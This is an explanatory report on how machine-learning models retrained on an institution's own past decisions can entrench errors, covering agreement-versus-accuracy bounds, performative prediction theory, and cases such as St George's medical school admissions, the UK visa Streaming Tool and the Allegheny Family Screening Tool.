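# How models trained on an institution's past decisions entrench its errors

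## What it means to learn from one's own decisions

In machine learning, a computer program derives a rule, called a model, from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Banks use models to estimate which applicants will repay a loan, universities to rank candidates, police forces to choose where to patrol, and online platforms to find posts that break their rules. The examples usually come from the institution's own files on the results of its earlier decisions, and the institution often tests the model by checking how well it matches those same files. A mistake in the files can therefore pass into the model, go undetected in the test, and affect the decisions recorded in the next set of files.

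Such a loop can preserve an old mistake, enlarge it or gradually reduce it, and people inside the institution may not be able to tell which is happening.

### Four quantities in every case

When someone applies to a bank for a loan, the *true answer*, or ground truth, is whether the applicant would repay if the bank lent the money. It exists whether or not anyone observes it. The *decision* is whether the bank lent or refused. The *recorded label* is the entry in the files that the bank treats as the answer when it trains a model, such as "missed three payments." The *prediction* is the model's output, either a probability of default or a yes or no.

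In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue for distinguishing predictions, final decisions and outcomes, because a prediction affects people through what an official then does with it. They cite a large pilot study that randomly gave some caseworkers access to a tool that recommended employment programs for jobseekers. Those caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

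The gap between the true answer and the recorded label causes most of the trouble. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call such a label a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody recorded. Re-arrest stands in for reoffending, a supervisor's review for job performance, and the cost of care for medical need. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, recounts the well-known case of a widely used American healthcare algorithm that predicted costs instead of needs and so favored white patients over Black patients, a problem that better cost forecasts would not have fixed.

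Past data cannot show how far a proxy departs from the true outcome, because the data does not include the true outcome. As Guerdan and colleagues point out, someone has to assume a link between the two, and many developers tacitly assume that they are equal. One way to expose this assumption is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and ask what could still be wrong. Often the problem is that the label itself does not match the true outcome.

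Training means adjusting a model until its outputs fit the recorded labels in a set of examples. Retraining means doing this again on newer data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes retraining as a closed loop, since the model in use helps generate the data for its successor. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that among applicants with a predicted default risk of 10%, about 10% default. In practice those frequencies come from recorded labels, so a well-calibrated model can match a faulty record. Drift is change over time in the process that generates the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes drift with outside causes, such as an aging patient population, from drift caused by the model's own use.

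### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers often measure agreement, the share of cases in which the model's output matches the recorded label, but report it as accuracy, which is the share in which the output matches the true answer.

For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic connects the two. Suppose the recorded label is just the past decision. Let *a* be the probability that a past decision was right, and *g* the probability that the model agrees with it. With only two possible answers, the model can be right in two ways: by agreeing with a right decision or by disagreeing with a wrong one. Write *x* for the share of cases in which the decision was right and the model agreed. The share in which the decision was wrong and the model disagreed is then 1 − *a* − *g* + *x*, and adding the two gives

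accuracy = 1 − *a* − *g* + 2*x*.

The institution can observe *g*. It cannot observe *x*, which depends on where the disagreements fall. But *x* cannot exceed the smaller of *a* and *g*, and it cannot be less than *a* + *g* − 1. Putting in these extremes gives

*a* + *g* − 1 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *g*|,

provided that *a* + *g* − 1 is positive. (If it is negative, the lower limit is 1 − *a* − *g*.)

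Consider an example in which officials decided 1,000 cases with an accuracy *a* of 0.85, and a model agrees with them at a rate *g* of 0.95. The officials were right in 850 cases, and the model departs from them in 50. It is right in 900 cases if every departure corrects a wrong decision, and in 800 if every departure replaces a right one. Its accuracy is therefore between 80% and 90%, so it may be better or worse than the officials it learned from. Raising agreement to 100% would make its accuracy 85%, which is a loss for a model that had reached 90%. In this example, any agreement above 92.5%, the midpoint between *a* and 1, always overstates accuracy.

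All of this assumes a value for *a*, the share of old decisions that were right, but nobody inside the loop knows that value, and it can't be determined from the files. Someone who believes 95% of the old decisions were right will estimate the same model's accuracy at between 90% and 100%, while someone who believes 70% were right will estimate it at between 65% and 75%.

Medicine has long faced this problem, because manufacturers often have to compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that also makes mistakes. The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that agreement "is not a measure of 'correctness'", since two tests can agree and both be wrong. Poor agreement does not show which test is wrong either, and the FDA knows of no statistical method that would. It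 also objects to the common practice of rechecking only the results on which the tests disagree. In the example above, even a flawless review of the 50 disputed files would miss the shared errors, the 100 to 150 cases among the other 950 in which the model and the officials made the same mistake.

Bounds of this kind can be informative when outside knowledge is available. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the tightest possible bounds for medical tests, without assuming how the errors of a test and its reference test relate, and applies them to a popular rapid test for COVID-19. The manufacturer's study had compared the rapid test with laboratory PCR, which itself misses some infections. Against PCR, the rapid test seemed to miss 8.3% of infections in the interim results and 15.4% in the final ones. If PCR catches 90% of infections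 and never raises a false alarm, the true figure was between 20% and 23.9%. That range is narrow and useful, but it depends on other studies of how often PCR fails, and a visa office or a bank seldom has a comparable study of its own past decisions.

In earlier work that Obradović reviews, apparent performance was too low when the two tests erred independently and too high when their errors strongly coincided. A model trained to reproduce past decisions is almost by construction in the second case, because it learns to repeat the errors in those decisions.

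Questions with more than two possible answers require even more outside knowledge. *Multi-class Probabilistic Bounds for Self-learning* (2021) bounds a model's true error by its error against imperfect labels, but the calculation needs a table of how often each true answer receives each label. It also fails if the labels do not correlate reasonably well with the truth, and that correlation is what is in doubt here.

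### How a decision gets into later data

Past decisions reach the training data by at least five routes, and each hides the true answer in a different way.

The label a model is trained to predict may be the past decision itself. A school that trains a grading program on teachers' past essay marks has no measure of an essay's quality apart from the mark. If the teachers habitually marked down essays written in a certain dialect, the lower mark is the correct answer in training. The admissions program at St George's, a London medical school, learned in this way from the choices of the school's selectors.

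A decision can also determine whether anyone sees an outcome. An employer learns how well someone does a job only after hiring them. The labels for the people it hires may be accurate, but the people it rejects have no labels. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and lending is the standard example.

An institution's choice of where to look also shapes its data. Police record offenses mostly in the streets they patrol. This resembles the hiring case, except that the employer keeps a file on the candidate it turned down, while an offense that nobody noticed leaves no record. A street without patrols can therefore appear in the data to have no crime.

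Decisions based on a prediction can change the outcome, and so change the data on which the model is later trained or judged. This is called performative prediction. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, give the example of a shop whose software forecasts a shortage. The shop restocks early, the shortage never comes, and the sales record looks like that of a product with steady demand. Similarly, a hospital alert can prompt the care that saves a patient and afterwards count as a false alarm. Predictions can also bring about what they forecast. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a model predicts that a patient in intensive care has a high chance of dying, which may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. The patient then dies, and the prediction appears correct in the record.

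An institution may want its decision to change the outcome. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, discuss American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate in order to help them do so. The record can mislead someone who later reads it without knowing about the help. The school needed to know whether the pupil would have graduated without support, and nobody can observe that for a pupil who received it.

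Finally, the model's output can serve directly as a label, without an official's decision or an observed outcome in between. A mail program might sort unlabeled messages with its current spam filter and train the next filter on the result. This is self-training, and *Multi-class Probabilistic Bounds for Self-learning* calls the labels it produces "potentially erroneous." Hardt treats language models that learn from text written by earlier models as another data loop of this kind.

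*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) presents the most developed of the alternative schemes. It reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops in them by the part of the decision process that the decision alters.

| Loop, as Pagan and colleagues name it | What the decision alters | Example | Nearest route above |
|---|---|---|---|
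| Sampling | Who turns up as a case | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that understands them badly | Where anyone looks |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Changed outcome |
| Feature | The facts on file about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | None; it alters the model's inputs |
| ML model | Which cases join the training data | Employers learn the skills only of those they hire | Unseen outcome; where anyone looks |
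| Outcome | The result itself | A higher interest rate makes default likelier | Changed outcome |

These feedback loops can also be adversarial, meaning that people adapt to the rule. For example, students may drill for an admissions test without becoming better prepared for college. Several loops can run at once, and a lending system can have all five.

The scheme has no separate category for decisions that are themselves labels, or for model outputs used as labels. It assumes that each case has an outcome distinct from the decision, and that someone eventually observes that outcome in at least some cases. This assumption fits lending better than essay marking. The scheme also groups hiring, lending and patrols together, which makes sense mathematically but obscures the practical difference between a case whose outcome is missing and a case that was never recorded.

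### Errors that stay, grow or disappear

An error is entrenched when it survives retraining because the data that would correct it are never produced or never used. This differs from amplification, in which the error grows from one round of retraining to the next.

A model's agreement with past decisions reveals little about whether its own decisions are right. Suppose an institution has labeled 1,000 files, 850 of them correctly. Each new model matches 95% of the labels it learned from, changes the other 50, and supplies the labels for the next round. The institution measures 95% agreement every time, whichever labels the models change. If all 50 changes correct wrong labels, the number of right answers rises from 850 to 1,000 in three rounds. If they all replace right labels with wrong ones, it falls to 700. If they split evenly, it stays at 850.

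Whether an error disappears, persists or grows depends largely on the kind of mistake. Occasional random mistakes tend to disappear, because a model that learns the general pattern won't reproduce them. Systematic mistakes persist because they are part of the pattern the model learns. Errors usually grow only when there is some further cause, such as a wrong decision that affects the evidence that arrives next.

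Pagan and colleagues produced all three results in small simulations of a platform that decides whether to recommend a video to each of 1,000 users in two groups. The researchers set each user's real interest themselves, so they could check the model's estimates against it. In one run, the platform initially underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error disappeared as it recorded more accurate information about what users wanted. In another run, the recommendation itself raised or lowered the chance of a click. A model that started out unbiased came to predict clicks, the recorded label, quite well, but it overestimated one group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the other's by about the same amount.

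In a further run, the one closest to entrenchment, the platform learned only from users to whom it had recommended the video. Its error soon disappeared for the keener group but lasted longer for the other. It eventually faded there too, but only because noise in the data occasionally led the platform to recommend the video to someone it would normally have passed over, which gave it something to learn from.

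These are toy models with hand-picked settings. They show that a loop can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias, but not how often each happens in real institutions. They also show that an error can grow for a while and then settle. A model that has settled in this way is called performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data its use produces returns the same model, though that model can still be wrong.

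## Imitating past decision-makers in admissions, visas and child protection

When the label recorded in each file is an official's past decision, the files can only be used to test whether a program trained on them agrees with the officials.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1980s St George's, in London, had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of them and rejected the rest on their application forms alone. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to reduce the work of reading the forms. The school also hoped the program would make selection more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that Franglen analyzed how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection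 panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system."

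A high correlation with the panel therefore didn't show that the program was fair. Suppose the panel would have turned away the same 60 people. A fair program would have invited them to interview and, if the number of interviews was fixed, turned away 60 others. It would have differed from the panel on 120 applications, or 6% of the total, and so would have been judged worse by the standard Franglen used to adjust the program.

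*A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how the bias came to light. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had written to the dean several times to ask how it selected students. In November 1986 he happened to pass an office where William Evans, a junior administrator, was running the program. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19, good enough for an interview. He then asked Evans to change the applicant to a non-white woman, and the score rose to 37, which meant rejection.

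The next day Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. By the time of the editorial, the school had offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

Earlier checks had not exposed the problem. A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and, by Collier's account, saw nothing wrong. Evans raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. The school's figures also looked good, since 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. But as Lowry and Macpherson point out, the share among students is hard to interpret without the share among applicants, which nobody could calculate because the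 forms did not record race. The Commission recommended adding a question about race.

Collier's test worked because it did not depend on the panel's gradings. He changed two facts about an applicant, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the score moved. He could do this without knowing who would have made a good doctor, because he knew that sex and race should not affect the score.

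The program entrenched the error, but neither account suggests that the error grew. Collier recalls that when he confronted Franglen, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." But once the computer had taken over the first stage, the panel no longer graded all the applicants. New files could show only the program's decisions, so they would not have revealed any change in the selectors' views.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

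Psychologists had evidence to support the reasonable hope that a program would be more consistent than the staff. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a simple formula that imitates an expert could be more accurate than the expert, even if nobody gave the formula any right answers.

Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based only on each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he built a formula by finding the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the ratings and the formula with the patients' recorded diagnoses, which he had not used to build the formula. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. Of the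 29 formulas, 86% did better than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better.

The gain was small, and in one of the sample's seven patient groups the typical psychologist scored higher than the typical formula (0.20 against 0.13). The diagnoses were also clinicians' conclusions, though based on more information than the questionnaire.

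The mathematics explains both the gain and its limit. Call the correlation between a judge's ratings and the true answers the judge's validity. Goldberg used an equation that splits it into parts:

judge's validity = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *N*

model's validity = *G* × *R*ₑ

Here *R*ₑ measures how well the best possible weighting of the available facts predicts the truth. *G* measures how closely the judge's weighting resembles that best one. *R*ₛ measures how consistently the judge applies their own weighting from case to case. *N* is whatever the judge gains from patterns that a weighted sum cannot express. A formula that models the judge applies the same weights to every case, so it replaces *R*ₛ with 1, but it also loses *N*.

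For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46 and *R*ₛ was 0.77. The formula's validity was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's validity by about 0.07 and the special patterns raised it by only about 0.05, so it ended up slightly below the formula's.

Imitation cannot improve *G*. If a judge gives too much weight to the wrong fact, so does the formula. Fitting the weights to the actual diagnoses could have reached 0.46, but that requires knowing those diagnoses. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser, who expected machine imitation to be more consistent than human judges and therefore somewhat more valid, but also to repeat any misconceptions the judges shared.

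Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average had a validity of 0.35, higher than that of the typical psychologist or the typical formula, and a formula fitted to the average did no better (0.33). Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, leaving little for a formula to remove.

Robyn Dawes found the same effect in university admissions, then cast doubt on the usual explanation for it. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews five comparisons of human judges with models of those judges, and the models were more accurate in all five. But Dawes and his colleague Corrigan had also built thousands of formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each fact should count for or against. These did about as well as the models of the judges, and often better. Formulas that gave every fact equal weight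 did better still.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling psychosis from neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois graduate students' grades, predicted by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty's later ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
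| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

*Average correlation with the true answer or later outcome.*

The fourth row concerns a real admissions committee, though its figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. The table suggests that the models outperformed the judges mainly because they were consistent, and that the judges' weights added little. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter and whether each counts for or against, but bad at combining them.

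Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study by Libby, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. When Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and reanalyzed the data, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, was right 80% of the time.

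This is a good argument for replacing erratic human judgment with a fixed rule, but a weaker one for learning that rule from the judges. The argument also depends on the judges having chosen sensible facts to consider. At St George's, the facts included applicants' surnames and birthplaces, which the selectors had weighed in ways unrelated to merit.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

A made-up admissions round shows how imitation can both raise accuracy and deepen an injustice. Suppose 1,500 people apply and all of them deserve an interview. On a fair scale each would score 60, and the school interviews everyone who scores at least 55. But the selectors' scores vary with mood, fatigue and luck, which add 10 points, subtract 10 points or change nothing, with equal probability. Every selector also takes 8 points off each of the 300 applicants with foreign-sounding names.

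The other 1,200 applicants score 70, 60 or 50, so two-thirds of them get an interview. The 300 score 62, 52 or 42, and only a third do. The selectors make the right decision for 800 people in the first group and 100 in the second, an accuracy of 60%.

A model fitted to these scores predicts the average for each group. The random swings nearly cancel, typically leaving the average off by about half a point with 300 scores and about a twentieth of a point with 30,000. The deduction remains because it is in every one of those scores, and more data only makes the model's estimate of it more precise. The model gives about 60 to everyone in the larger group and about 52 to everyone in the smaller one, so all 1,200 in the larger group get interviews and none of the 300 in the smaller group do.

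The model is 80% accurate, compared with 60% for the selectors. But it never selects applicants with foreign-sounding names, who used to have a one-in-three chance because random variation in the selectors' judgments could outweigh their prejudice.

The shared error changes a decision only if it moves a score across the cutoff. With a deduction of 4 points instead of 8, the smaller group would score 56, and the model would interview everyone even though the scores still contained the error. The result also depends on whether all the selectors share the error. If only one selector in ten took off the 8 points, and the school assigned files at random, the average deduction would be 0.8 points. The model would then take 0.8 points off every applicant in the smaller group, instead of 8 points off only those whose files would have gone to that selector.

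Hiding the names from the model would solve the problem in this example, because the model would have to spread the deduction over all 1,500 applicants, at 1.6 points each, and everyone would pass. In real files, other facts often give the same information, as birthplace did at St George's, and a model can learn the deduction from those.

### The British visa Streaming Tool

A visa refusal, like a medical school rejection, can seldom be checked against what happens later. The applicant stays at home, so nobody learns whether they would have left Britain on time. In 2015 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced the Streaming Tool, which used nationality and other data to rate visa applications red, amber or green for risk. Officials still made the final decisions.

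The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the Home Office to court with support from Foxglove, a digital rights group. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), a notice from the charity's barristers, describes the alleged feedback loop. Applicants of "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores, so officials examined their applications more skeptically and refused more of them. The Home Office then used the high refusal rates to justify keeping those nationalities on the suspect list. The charity's legal policy director called the bias "self-amplifying," which in this report's terms is a claim of amplification as well as entrenchment.

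Those are the litigants' claims, and no court ruled on them. The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020, before any judgment, and promised a redesign. The charity said that this effectively conceded the case. The Home Office told the *Guardian* that it did not accept the allegations, as EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications* reports. (EIN is an information service on immigration law.)

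The loop would work as alleged only if a red rating caused refusals that the application did not warrant, and those refusals then raised the nationality's risk rating. Official inspectors looked mainly at the first step. In 2017 they worried that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool" and noted that the Home Office's quality checks did not account for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

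A later inspection by David Bolt, quoted in EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency*, found that officials did not automatically refuse red applications and were comfortable recommending visas for some of them. But they granted nearly all the green ones, 99.5% in the Croydon office, and the inspection found it "less clear" that officials with high daily targets judged each on its merits. The grant rate alone doesn't show whether the tool was good at finding safe applicants or officials had stopped checking.

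Nobody has published figures on how much a red rating raised the chance of refusal for otherwise identical applications, so the loop is plausible but its strength is unknown.

### The tool that replaced it

The first replacement ignored nationality. Staff checked each applicant by hand against four criteria: recent travel, the cost of the trip relative to income, steady employment, and a planned stay of less than a month. An applicant who met at least three went to a junior official as "non-complex," and the rest to a more senior one as "complex." In October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination, under a ministerial authorization that permits discrimination by nationality. The next month it introduced a partly automated version, the Complexity Application Routing Solution.

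*An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) describes this system as it stood in January 2023. A nationality could be listed because many of its nationals had claimed asylum in Britain, or because officials had often refused them under two rules on false statements and deception. Home Office managers said they refreshed the list twice a year. The litigants' central complaint therefore still applied in part, because refusals helped decide whom officials examined more closely, and closer examination can produce more refusals. The loop was narrower than the one they alleged, since only some kinds of refusal counted. Asylum claims also gave the Home Office some information that did not come from its visa officers.

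The system also used 41 more specific risk profiles to send applications to senior officials. The Home Office justified one by pointing out that about 6% of applicants who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The inspectors thought its criteria were too broad and could not see how it would reduce the risk, because it did not require any particular extra check.

Neal's inspectors checked a random sample of 100 applications to see whether the routing affected the decision. In 81, they were completely satisfied that there was no evidence of influence. In the other 19, the official had written that they had taken the routing into account. Staff said this was standard wording, meant to show that an official of the right grade had handled the case. The inspectors considered the wording at odds with the guidance on confirmation bias. Overall, they concluded that the Home Office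 had designed out the old tool's ethical problems.

The 81% is only weak evidence for that conclusion. A case note can show that an official cited the routing, but a note that doesn't mention the routing doesn't show that the official ignored it. Sending similar applications down different routes and comparing the results would give stronger evidence. Staff also gave the inspectors mixed accounts. Several officials said they never looked at the routing. One manager said that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue," and that routing now influenced decisions less than it used to, which implies that it still had some influence.

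The Home Office also checked for wrongly issued visas more thoroughly than for wrongly refused ones. Its "harm" teams studied cases in which visitors who had been given visas then claimed asylum, applied to stay or broke their visa conditions. The teams could work out what had gone wrong and add what they learned to the routing system. The inspection describes no similar follow-up of people whom the Home Office had refused. Managers did review samples of decisions, including refusals, but such a review tests whether the reasoning fits the file, not whether the applicant would have gone home.

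For one nationality, the imbalance began before the decision. The risk profiles called for extra checks on certain applications, but managers found that these made too much work. They told officials to decide first and send an application for the extra checks only if they meant to grant the visa. This arrangement can catch mistaken grants but not mistaken refusals, some of which may then count toward the nationality's place on the list.

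The Home Office called the system "interim" but had not said how long it would last or what would follow. Managers told the inspectors that they planned to write closer scrutiny of some nationalities into the Immigration Rules.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, people call a hotline to report that a child may be at risk. County staff can choose whether to investigate some of these reports, mainly those of neglect. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. It calculates the score from hundreds of items in public records, which have included earlier contact with child welfare, Medicaid, mental health treatment, jail and probation.

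According to a brief by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. It does not predict whether someone will hurt or neglect the child. The tool does not purely imitate hotline workers, because it predicts a later and more serious decision that a judge makes. But a judge normally sees a family only after the agency has investigated it, so the label is partly the result of the agency's own choices.

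In an invented example, the hotline receives reports on 1,000 families from each of two neighborhoods, and 100 children in each are in serious danger. Staff investigate 60% of the reports from the first neighborhood and 30% from the second, chosen without regard to danger, and judges remove every endangered child the investigators find. The files show 60 removals in the first neighborhood and 30 in the second. A model that predicted removals perfectly would rate the first neighborhood twice as dangerous as the second. In training, the 70 endangered children whom nobody found in the second neighborhood would count as safe at home.

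The county wanted to make screening decisions more accurate and consistent, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The tool can process hundreds of records on everyone in a household during a call, which a hotline worker cannot do. The county also had reason to predict removal, because it is a serious event that the files record clearly, whereas much neglect is never discovered.

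The county also took steps to limit the tool's influence on its own label. Hotline workers can override the score, and the social worker who later investigates the family, the family itself and its lawyers are not allowed to see it (Ho and Burke, 2023, *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*, Associated Press). A high score therefore cannot directly influence an investigator's judgment of whether a child is in danger. It can still affect whether there is an investigation, and a removal is much less likely without one.

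Critics object mainly to the data. Poor families leave more traces in public records than families who pay for private care, so a score based on those records may count poverty as a sign of danger. The tool has at times used data on disability benefits and psychiatric diagnoses. Traci LaLiberte, a child welfare researcher at the University of Minnesota, argues that these data measure what people cannot change instead of how they behave. Several people filed civil rights complaints in 2022, and the Associated Press reported in January 2023 that Justice Department lawyers were looking into the tool.

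The county replied that the disability data "is predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need more support. It also said it had sometimes dropped such data when updating the tool. The data's predictive value does not settle the dispute, because the outcome being predicted is a child's removal. If officials and judges have been too quick to remove children from disabled parents, disability will predict removal, and including it will make the tool more accurate at predicting removals. Disability will also predict removal if these children really are in more danger, so removal records alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. Records from outside the agency and the courts, such as those of hospital treatment for injuries, could help, and the designers' methodology report for the tool's second version includes a classification of hospital injuries.

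A risk score feeds back into later labels more strongly when staff follow it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on history and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decisions to match it. That would weaken this feedback for most families, though not for those with extreme scores. It would also leave in place any mistakes the caseworkers share.

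Oregon dropped a similar algorithm in 2022 over concerns about racial equity. Allegheny County still uses its own, which has been in service since August 2016, according to the department's web page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county has updated the tool several times and introduced the second version in December 2018. Any version trained on cases after August 2016 is trained partly on investigations that an earlier version prompted.

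## What repeated retraining converges to

If an institution keeps retraining a model on data that earlier versions helped produce, the successive versions may settle on one rule, swing back and forth, or move further from a stable rule each time. The theory of performative prediction describes when each of these happens. It also shows that a model can settle on a wrong rule, and that the error may not show up in the data the model helps produce.

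Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the question to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because people would react to the forecast and change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose a pollster forecasts a candidate's share of the vote, and the actual share changes smoothly as the forecast changes. Because a forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, at least one forecast from 0% to 100% must equal the result it causes.

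### Stable models and optimal models

A trained model is a set of numbers, called its parameters and written together as θ. A *loss* measures how far a prediction is from the recorded label, for example by squaring the difference, and a model's *risk* is its average loss over a set of data. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest risk, assuming that the data would be the same whichever model the institution used.

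Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field, drop that assumption. Their *distribution map*, D, gives for each model θ the data D(θ) that the institution would collect after deploying it, including both the cases that turn up and their labels. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the risk of model θ on the data that follow from deploying model φ. *Repeated risk minimization* is an idealized form of retraining. The institution deploys the current model θₜ, collects unlimited data, and chooses whichever model fits those data best:

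θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

A *performatively stable* model, which this step returns unchanged, has the lowest risk of any model on the data that it produces:

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every θ.

A model is *performatively optimal* if no alternative would have a lower risk on the data that the alternative itself would produce:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

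An institution can test whether its model is stable by retraining on its own records and checking whether the new model beats the one in use. To test whether the model is optimal, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it would have to compare every possible model on the data each would produce, and it has never deployed most of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces "do not refute the optimality of the model."

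Both definitions measure loss against the recorded labels rather than the true answers, so a model can be stable, or even optimal, and still be wrong about the cases.

### A biased coin

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the two kinds of model differ. A model predicts whether a coin will land heads, using one fact about each toss, X, which is either +1 or −1. The prediction itself affects the coin. With model θ in use, the chance of heads is

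½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is the real link between X and the coin, and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The model predicts a chance of ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared difference between that prediction and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

Under squared loss, the best prediction is the frequency that actually occurs. When X is +1 and model θₜ is in use, that frequency is ½ + μ + εθₜ, so retraining gives

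θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ.

A stable model must satisfy θ = μ + εθ, which means that θₛ = μ/(1 − ε).

Finding the optimal model requires the risk of each θ on its own data. Let *q* = μ + εθ, so that heads come up with frequency ½ + *q* when X is +1. The squared loss has two parts, the coin's own unpredictability, ¼ − *q*², and the squared gap between the frequency and the prediction, (*q* − θ)². Their sum is

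¼ − *q*² + (*q* − θ)² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θₒ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = +1 | Actual chance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a coin that no prediction had influenced | 0.100 | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

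The stable model is perfectly calibrated, but without its influence the coin would land heads only 60% of the time. If the institution wanted to learn about the coin apart from the model's effect on it, its estimate would be 4.3 percentage points too high, and retraining would produce the same estimate every time.

The optimal model is further from the truth, predicting 75% when the actual rate is 67.5%. It still has the lowest risk, because exaggerated predictions make the coin more biased and easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A video platform may be content to steer its users toward predictable choices, but low risk achieved by steering is little evidence that a court or a visa office has judged anyone correctly.

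### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated risk minimization converges to a single stable model, whatever model it starts from, if

ε < γ/*L*.

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the data to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The difference between two sets of data is the "earth mover's distance," the smallest average distance the cases in one set must move to match the other. *L* is the *smoothness* of the loss, which limits how much a change in the data can alter the push that training gives to the parameters. The original paper calls it β, which Hardt uses for something else. γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss, a measure of how sharply it curves upward around its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the less a given push can move that lowest point.

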